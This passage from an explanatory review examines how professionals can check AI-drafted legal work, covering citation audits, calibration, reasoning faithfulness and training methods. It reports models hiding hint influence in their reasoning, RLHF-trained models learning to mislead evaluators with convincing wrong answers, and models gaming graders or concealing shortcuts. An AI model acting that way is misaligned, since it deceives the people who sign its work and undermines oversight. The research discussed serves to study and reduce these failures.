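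The audit's rules probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. A claim also failed if the grader was uncertain. In at least the topic check, the grader saw only 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the fact check, evidence further down a long page would have counted as missing.

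Other audits give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A vendor that advertises "94% citation accuracy" should therefore say who measured it and what counted as support. All these audits predate the strongest models of late 2026.

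### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers can also buy tools that search a legal database and give the results to a language model, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was *misgrounded*, meaning that a source it cited didn't support a key claim. Claim 5 is misgrounded.

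Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in a similar share, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and hallucinated at the same rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination. Length might explain around half of the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

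A quick look at the source would miss many of the errors. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided, attributed a party's argument to the judge, or stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hid citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law but left the sentence in place. If so, a filter intended to protect lawyers hid the citation that could have exposed the error.

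These results are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. Results from a later comparison look better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) collected answers to 200 legal research questions in July 2025 from three specialist products and ChatGPT. The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Overall, the AI products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

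Graders gave partial credit for answers with minor errors or omissions, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost marks for missing details. More importantly, vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. As Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, the market leaders were absent, so the report can't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

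Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis that compare laws across American states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law has a particular provision. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build. In this table, precision is the share of the tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of existing provisions that it found.

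| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Lexis+ AI was more accurate than Westlaw AI but missed 71% of the provisions. A lawyer could catch many of Westlaw's false "yes" answers by opening the statutes it cited. To catch the omissions, the lawyer would have to search the laws of every state Lexis left out, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

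The comparison isn't entirely fair to the commercial tools. The answer key came from a survey that government lawyers spent months compiling, and it had omissions. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only for STARA, so the other tools may have lost marks for finding provisions the lawyers had missed. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

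### When the right authority isn't there

An audit of answers can't easily show what a tool does when it fails to find the right case. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with 5,314 passages from court opinions that cite another case. A model had to choose which of five holdings (legal rulings) came from the cited case, or say that none did. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer.

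The six general-purpose language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. In one example, all six chose the same wrong holding, so a lawyer who asked several assistants would have found them agreeing. These were mostly small, cheap models, and they used their lowest reasoning settings, so the best current models may do better.

Demir also tested *decision models*, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the 1,670 passages, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was available. Wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed.

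### When an AI grades the citations

People graded the answers in the studies by Magesh and colleagues and by Vals AI. In the Magesh study, a fourth person independently repeated 48 of the judgements and agreed with the original graders on 85.4% of them. AI models did the grading in the SourceCheckup, DeepTRACE, OpenBioRQ and PwC audits, because having people make tens of thousands of judgements would cost too much.

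The AI graders agreed with people to varying degrees. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the preprint that introduced SourceCheckup, the grader agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. In DeepTRACE, the correlation between the AI grader and human annotators was 0.62 on 100 judgements of support, which the researchers call moderate. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their grader after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements but don't report how often it agreed with people.

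Changing the grader can change the result. In OpenBioRQ, a second AI grader put the share of citations to the wrong paper at 10.6% instead of 15.9%. DeepTRACE used GPT-5 as its default grader, and GPT-5's research mode ranked first. Models can favour their own writing, so a different grader would have made that result more convincing, though GPT-5's research mode may well have been the best system.

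Grading errors will matter more as citations improve. Suppose a grader is wrong 12% of the time, whether or not the source supports the claim. If 30% of citations are really unsupported, the audit will report about 35%. If only 5% are, it will report about 16%, and most of those reported failures will be the grader's mistakes. An audit of a very good assistant therefore needs people to check at least the reported failures.

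### How to measure stated confidence

To measure calibration, researchers collect claims with stated confidence, check which are true and group the claims by confidence. A *reliability diagram* plots each group as a point, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of true claims up the side. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model fall below it. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of true claims, weighted by the number of claims in the group.

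The table shows invented results for 100 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True claims | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 11.5 points. A lawyer who trusted the marks would expect two or three errors among the fifty claims marked 95%, but there are ten. Skipping this most confident group would miss more than a third of all 28 errors.

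Of the 100 claims, 72 are true, so marking every claim as 72% certain would reduce the calibration error to zero. But identical marks can't help the lawyer choose which claims to check. The marks in the table are badly calibrated but more informative. If one true claim and one false claim are picked at random, the true one has the higher mark about 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for identical marks.

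### What models say about their own certainty

Models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, give close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Commercial assistants are usually much larger, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broader evaluations that also found overconfidence. The same paper found that the wording of the request strongly affected the confidence models reported, and that no way of asking was always best.

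Most of this research uses short questions with one answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *LoVeC* that methods for getting models to state their confidence rarely carry over to long answers, and they train models to put a confidence score after each statement. Little is known yet about how reliable ordinary assistants' stated confidence would be for each claim in a legal draft.

A model may contain better information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence reflects. As it works on an answer, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in these numbers that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer was right. An almost entirely separate pattern governed the confidence the model stated. A professional who reads "I'm 90% sure" may therefore learn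 little about the model's internal estimate.

That study covered numbers but not hedging words such as "apparently." DeepTRACE offers some indirect evidence that answers can sound restrained without being well supported. On debate questions, its AI grader rated none of the answers from Copilot's research mode as both one-sided and very confident, though about 95% of them were one-sided. Across all questions, 90% of the mode's relevant statements had no support in its sources.

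A separate model might give more useful warnings. In Demir's experiment, 73% to 89% of the time, the decision models gave "none" a higher probability for a passage without the right holding than for one with it. That is good enough to help a lawyer decide what to check first. But Demir also cites studies in which such models' calibration changed with the wording of a question, or their confidence stayed high when they had no relevant information.

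Even perfect calibration doesn't prevent errors. A model might correctly assign a citation a 40% chance of being right and include it in the brief anyway. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* therefore recommends measuring how many errors remain in the final text as well as how accurate the confidence scores are.

### Planted hints and displayed reasoning

Many assistants now display the reasoning they wrote before answering. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning includes an acknowledgment of this. If the hint changes 40 answers and the acknowledgment appears in 12 of those cases, the model's score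 is 30%.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a test of this kind. When the hint affected the answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The improvement is large, but R1's reasoning still left out the hint's influence in about two cases out of five.

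The score also depends heavily on the hint, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, but similar problems occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one court decision came before another, and yes again when asked whether it came after. Each explanation could look reasonable on its own. Reasoning models also contradicted themselves in this way, though less often than other models.

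Researchers have also cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models often reached the right answer anyway, which suggests that the written steps didn't fully determine the answer. It also reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that all these tests only compare outputs with each other and don't observe what happens inside the model. The objection limits what the tests can show about mechanisms, but it matters less to a lawyer, who mainly wants to know whether the explanation left out something that changed the answer.

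In practice, the hint might come from the lawyer. Suppose the lawyer mentions in the request that Ortiz left in the middle of March. The assistant writes March 14 and explains that it relied on the witness statement. The statement gives that date, so the explanation passes a check against the file. But the lawyer's remark may have led the assistant to prefer the statement to the dismissal letter, and the assistant may not mention this in its reasoning.

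If the reasoning acknowledges that the remark influenced the answer, the lawyer should take that seriously. The lack of an acknowledgment is much weaker evidence that the remark had no effect. Suppose such remarks change one answer in five, and the reasoning never includes a false acknowledgment. For a model whose reasoning acknowledges the influence 59% of the time, finding no acknowledgment lowers the chance that the remark changed the answer from 20% to about 9%. For a model with a 7% rate, the chance falls only to about 19%.

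The lawyer can still check the steps in displayed reasoning, even if they don't reflect how the assistant reached its answer. The lawyer can test whether the remark about mid-March affected the answer by asking again in a new conversation and leaving the remark out. A log kept by the software is better evidence of whether the assistant opened the dismissal letter than the assistant's own account.

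## Training experiments: what makes outputs harder or easier to check

A developer could train the model to write drafts that are easier to check, instead of leaving the lawyer to work around the assistant's unreliable reports about itself. Training makes rewarded outputs more common, so the result depends heavily on what the developer rewards. Rewarding outputs that people approve of can make errors harder to find, and so can rewarding correct answers.

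### What developers ask for

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. The new version is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on.

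OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to asking for checkable output in a new section on human oversight. Under this section, models should support oversight and correction and make their actions legible, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, adds that they should make errors and risks visible. An assistant that did this would tell the lawyer that it never opened the dismissal letter.

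But the section is mostly about people keeping control of AI systems, which is a different problem from finding a wrong date in a brief. A model could report all its uncertainty honestly and still write the fluent Ortiz paragraph that takes seventy minutes to check. The revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, and a model's style should now follow users' preferences more closely, so a lawyer who likes polished prose may get the version that is harder to check.

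Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of training. The January 2026 version asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also says that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to let people oversee its work. This comes closer to asking for checkable output, but the constitution doesn't specify the steps.

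Both documents describe aims, and neither company claims that its models always meet them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour differs from what the company intended. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." A signer would learn more from a measured standard, such as the share of planted errors that readers find in ten minutes.

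The Model Spec also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval." This is a danger because one of the most common training methods rewards approval.

### Rewarding approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write outputs that the second scores highly. If a rater in a hurry can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, the training rewards both.

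*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder to catch. The study used two models with seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

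The evaluators for the reading task were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could see the passage, but it was nearly 4,000 words long and would have taken about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators for the programming task were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

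For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes for the better of two answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
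|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The figures for wrong outputs cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's errors weren't simply on harder questions.

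In the cost model, this kind of training lowers *d*, the chance that a check finds an error. Suppose a lawyer checks 10,000 claims from each model, with 200 wrong in each set, and accepts wrong claims as often as the evaluators in the first row did. The lawyer would sign 82 errors from the original model and 130 from the trained one, after spending the same time checking each set.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the error easier to spot. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluator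 wrote. The original model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. An automatic detector that used the model's internal state did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

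An important weakness of the reading experiment is that the model may not have seen the passage. The paper's list of training data gives the model's input as the question and the two options, without the passage, but some of the published examples appear to quote it, so the list may be incomplete. If the model couldn't see the text, it had little chance of finding more right answers, and better rhetoric was the easiest way to a higher reward. An assistant that can open the client's file can improve honestly, by finding more right answers. The programming experiment doesn't have this problem, since the model saw the full task, although its reward was cruder than a real developer would use.

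None of the evaluators was a professional checking work they would have to sign. They earned more for correct judgements but had nothing like a lawyer's licence at stake.

### Rewarding correctness

Wen and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of rewarding correct answers, whatever people thought of them, and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the problems. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell.

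The reasons differed between the tasks. In the reading task, the model had no incentive to improve its explanations. They generally weren't convincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure." In the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, perhaps because a program that works needs less explaining. In both tasks, evaluators accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on approval.

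The reading result is probably still an improvement for a signer, since doubting a right answer does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. But a company that judged its models by user ratings would hardly notice the gain and might choose the other model.

Training a model to be more accurate can make its outputs harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. They had the most trouble with problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

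These models are old now, and it is less clear how strongly the effect applies to the assistants of late 2026, which companies train with a mixture of rewards. In the consulting study, GPT-4 produced arguments for its recommendations when users questioned them. This is consistent with Wen's results but doesn't show that RLHF was the cause.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues proposed a remedy based on the interactive proof. In their *prover-verifier game*, the prover and the verifier are both language models, and the training goes in rounds:

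1. A small verifier learns to score solutions. Its examples include correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and it learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. A much larger prover receives different problems and, for each one, a randomly chosen role. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts. In the misleading role, which the researchers call "sneaky," it should write an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts.
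3. Software compares the prover's final answer with the known answer, and the prover is rewarded according to its role and the verifier's score.
4. The new solutions go into the next verifier's examples, and both models start again from their original state.

In the version that worked best, the prover loses a point if the verifier scores its solution below the average of several attempts at the same problem. If the solution scores above the average, a prover in the helpful role gains the difference for a correct answer and loses it for a wrong one, and the reverse applies in the misleading role. For example, a wrong answer that scores 0.8 above average loses 0.8 points in the helpful role and earns 0.8 in the misleading role.

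Unlike a model trained on approval, the helpful role therefore gains from being convincing only when it is right. The misleading role gives the verifier persuasive mistakes to learn from. In one example from late in training, three rooms have 1,150 square feet to paint and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, so the painters need four gallons. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three. The rest of the solution is sound, and a reader who skims it could miss the error as easily as the lawyer could miss March 14.

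The game is meant to achieve completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a model of the prover's kind could write. Both are needed because a verifier could accept every correct solution by accepting everything, or achieve soundness by rejecting everything. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised game, which real networks only approximate, the two properties hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome, one that neither side could improve on.

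The verifier became harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate attackers against a verifier that had been trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for the prover, none fooled it after the first round. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable for several rounds.

### What people could check after the game

In the main human test, 75 paid contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements with the same 45-second limit. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the solutions were correct much more often than those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, and about as easy to judge. So the method kept solutions readable as the model improved, but didn't make them easier to check than at the start.

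People also caught fewer of the misleading solutions from later rounds, which suggests that solutions that fool a small model can also fool people. This result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected it. There has been little testing of whether the training protects people from a model that is trying to mislead them.

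When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check solutions at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They didn't tune every setting, so the settings may be part of the problem.

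A prover could also game the verifier through style. Under a different reward, the helpful and misleading solutions developed recognisably different formats, and the researchers think the verifier learned to tell them apart by format instead of learning to find errors. Lawyers could similarly start to treat tidiness as evidence that a claim is correct if the assistant's tidy, well-quoted claims are nearly always right.

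The method needs problems with known answers, and school maths has many. A developer could find some in law, such as what date a case file gives for an event or whether a quotation appears in a published decision. Whether a decision supports an argument is harder to label, and lawyers would disagree about some of the labels. A model trained on dates and quotations might also write arguments that are easier to check, but Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of problems and didn't test this.

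### The legibility tax and a translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

The more legible model's lower accuracy is a serious drawback for a signer. Out of 1,000 answers, the more accurate model gets 200 wrong, and a signer who catches half of them signs 100 errors. The more legible model gets 400 wrong, so the signer would have to catch three quarters of them to keep the number of signed errors at 100, and would then have 300 answers to redo instead of 100.

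Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a *solver* only for correctness, then freeze it. A *translator* takes the problem and the solver's solution and writes a version that a smaller verifier can check.

The translator also has two roles. In the first, it must keep the solver's final answer and present it convincingly. In the second, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in both kinds of text, and the rounds continue much as before.

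| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The contrast with the ordinary game may be exaggerated, because that game's prover had to write the checkable proof without any scratch work first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's poor score.

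The paper shows that the tax can nearly disappear on school maths with small models, but not that readers benefit, because it didn't test whether people could check the translations. The published samples generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but a misleading summary can also be short and structured.

Training encourages the translator to avoid text that looks doubtful even when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. The translator writes four versions of each solution. A version that the verifier scores above average earns a reward if the solver was right and a penalty if the solver was wrong. But a version scored below average loses two points either way, and with four versions the penalty for a convincing one can't exceed about 1.7, so when the solver is wrong, a convincing version still loses less than a doubtful one.

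Kim and Lee also call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker test than requiring a faithful explanation, because a translator might support the answer with reasons the solver never used. As Fok and Weld argued, such an explanation is tolerable if the reader can verify the reasons independently.

In a law office, a translator could split the fluent Ortiz paragraph into separate claims with quotations and page numbers. It would need access to the client's file to do this well. If it had only the solver's paragraph, it could present the March 14 date very clearly but would have no information about the dismissal letter.

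### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can also train the confidence levels that a model states beside its claims. A model rewarded only for right answers is not penalised for claiming 99% confidence in a guess. The *Brier score* penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The reward is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty.

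| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 | 0 − 0.36 = −0.36 | 0.36 |

The bluff does better when the answer is right but loses on average. In general, if *p* is the true chance of being right and *c* the stated confidence, the average reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The first term rises with accuracy, and the second, the Brier penalty, is smallest when the model states its true chance of being correct. The reward needs both terms because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

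Unlike expected calibration error, the Brier score also rewards marks that help the lawyer choose what to check. For the hundred hypothetical claims in the earlier calibration table, the overconfident marks have an average penalty of 0.207. Marking every claim 72% would lower it slightly, to 0.202. Keeping the three groups and correcting their marks to 55%, 70% and 80% would lower it further, to 0.193.

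In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of this form. The models became much better calibrated without losing accuracy, even on kinds of questions they hadn't trained on, whereas ordinary training for correctness tended to make calibration worse. The questions had answers that software could mark, and the researchers measured the confidence figures but didn't test whether a professional made better decisions with them.

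Long drafts are harder because each statement needs its own confidence mark and somebody has to establish whether it is true. The LoVeC method is a step toward marking each statement, but scoring every statement lets a model raise its average reward by adding obvious ones. Suppose a draft makes ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being right and marked as such, so the average reward is 0.64. If the model adds ten statements that are certainly true, such as that the dismissal letter is addressed to Ms. Ortiz, the average rises to 0.82. The draft looks better calibrated and more accurate, but the lawyer has twice as many statements to read. Scoring the model on a fixed list of the claims a brief needs would remove the incentive to add them.

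Calibration training also can't tell the model what is in a document it never opened, such as the dismissal letter.

### Training models to confess

For that kind of gap, an account of what the assistant did may be more useful than a percentage. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. An AI judge rewarded the report only for honesty, and this did not affect the reward for the answer.

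The main idea is to reward the answer and the report separately. If admitting a shortcut lowered the answer's score, training would teach the model not to admit it. Separate rewards remove that penalty. In tests designed to provoke problems such as invented facts and cheating on a task, the model often admitted in its report what it had concealed in its answer, and training modestly improved the model's honesty.

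The model may take the shortcut as often as before, because the reward for the answer is unchanged. The lawyer benefits only by reading the report and acting on it. The model also can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, so it probably wouldn't disclose that it had misread a decision.

The assistant could game the judge by admitting to every possible fault. A report that lists twenty possible faults will contain most of the real ones, but the lawyer would soon ignore it, as people ignore the notice that AI can make mistakes. The judge therefore has to penalise false admissions as well as missing ones, and it needs evidence of what happened, such as a log of the documents the assistant opened. Otherwise it may reward a report that only sounds candid.

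A confession could still help the lawyer find the missing appeal decision, unlike almost everything else in these experiments. If the assistant reported "I did not search for decisions after 2024", the lawyer would know what to search for. However, the tests used automatic grading and didn't measure whether professionals read such reports or found more errors with them.

### Rewarding citations that support the claim

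A developer could likewise reward a model whenever a cited source supports its claim. The audits' scoring methods could serve as rewards, but a model could easily game each of them. It can raise its citation precision by citing sources only for its safest claims, and its recall by leaving out claims that are hard to support, including ones the client's case depends on.

It could also write claims so weak that almost any source supports them. "Courts have considered the timing of dismissals" would get the full score if it cited *Harlow*, but it would be useless in a brief. Some weakening is desirable, though, because many legal drafts claim more than their authorities support.

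Training a model against an AI grader can also teach it to exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose 30% of a model's citations lack support and the grader is wrong 12% of the time. If the developer kept only the citations the grader accepted, the share lacking support would fall to about 5.5%. But the remaining bad citations are the ones the grader wrongly accepted, and a model that keeps training on the grader's judgments may learn to produce more of them, much as Wen's model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

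The reward could include a word-for-word software check on quotations, which doesn't need a model's opinion and can't be swayed by persuasive writing. But the irrelevant passage from *Pell* would still pass, so a lawyer would have to read it.

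## How to test an assistant with the people who sign

A developer has to show the *Pell* quotation to lawyers to find out whether they will notice that it concerns unemployment benefits. One way to do this is a proposed trial that combines parts of several published designs. A developer, hospital or law firm could run it.

### The same drafts in two presentations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came close to the design that signers need. People saw facts that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife research and judged whether each was correct. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Depending on the group, people could consult the whole article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI's explanation. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the whole article, and faster. People with the explanations were also fast but caught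 fewer errors.

A test for signers would have professionals review whole drafts and decide whether to sign them. At a law firm, for example, each lawyer would have three hours to review twelve short memos like the one about Ms. Ortiz, using the client files and a legal database. Four of the memos would contain one planted error each. The researchers would randomly assign half of the lawyers to see the memos as fluent paragraphs and the rest to see the same content as separate claims with evidence. The lawyers could correct a memo and sign it, or refuse to sign and say why.

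The assistant should build both presentations after the researchers have planted the errors, without being told where they are. A researcher who arranged the evidence by hand might put the dismissal letter beside the date because they already knew the date was wrong, and the trial would then measure help that no real assistant had given.

### What to measure

The catch rate is the main result, but a lawyer who deleted every claim would catch every false one. The trial therefore also has to count needless corrections, in which the signer deletes a correct claim, weakens it or makes it wrong. These can be common. When *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of computer hardware designs, the models missed only 28 of 504 real bugs but rejected about 22% of correct designs. At those rates, a reviewer of 1,000 claims with 20 errors would catch about 19 of the errors and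 reject about 216 correct claims.

Some corrections that look needless will be right, because the assistant's drafts also contain mistakes that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it identified a real defect. In a trial with signers, experts should judge each unexpected correction.

The researchers should also record the minutes each lawyer spends and the errors that remain in the signed memos. Either the assistant or the lawyer may have introduced these errors, so independent experts have to audit the final text. The experts should see every memo in the same format, so the layout doesn't reveal which group it came from.

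*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends a blind audit of this kind for any claim that AI saves time. It also combines time and errors in one figure, the break-even cost of an error, which is the minutes saved divided by the extra errors let through. In an earlier experiment that the paper reanalyses, consultants who used GPT-4 on a deliberately difficult task finished 11.5 minutes sooner on average, but their share of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245) to correct.

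Testers can use the same figure to judge whether a safer presentation is worth the extra time. Suppose presenting claims separately adds three minutes of a lawyer's time per memo and leaves five fewer errors per 100 memos. Avoiding each error then takes 60 minutes of the lawyer's time, or $200, which is very little if an error in a signed memo costs $20,000.

### Why trust ratings can't replace these measures

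Asking lawyers whether they trust or like the assistant would be much cheaper, but people can report more trust while catching fewer errors, as they did when given AI explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Their review found 22 studies that measured this directly, 20 of which tested novices.

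People may also be unable to learn how good an assistant is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed difficult reasoning questions with a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. A lawyer who never hears about the missing appeal decision gets no feedback either, so the lawyer's satisfaction is weak evidence of the draft's quality.

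Logs of which documents lawyers open are more useful than ratings, but they can't replace the catch rate either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people less influenced by planted misinformation tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after verifying the model's response. Logs could show whether the separate claims encouraged similar habits.

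### Planting errors that resemble real ones

Each lawyer should get one invented source, one misquotation, one misdescribed source and one omission. A hospital would need equivalent errors, such as a physical examination recorded in the note of a telephone consultation, where none could have taken place. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that AI scribes sometimes made this error by turning the patient's history into an examination.

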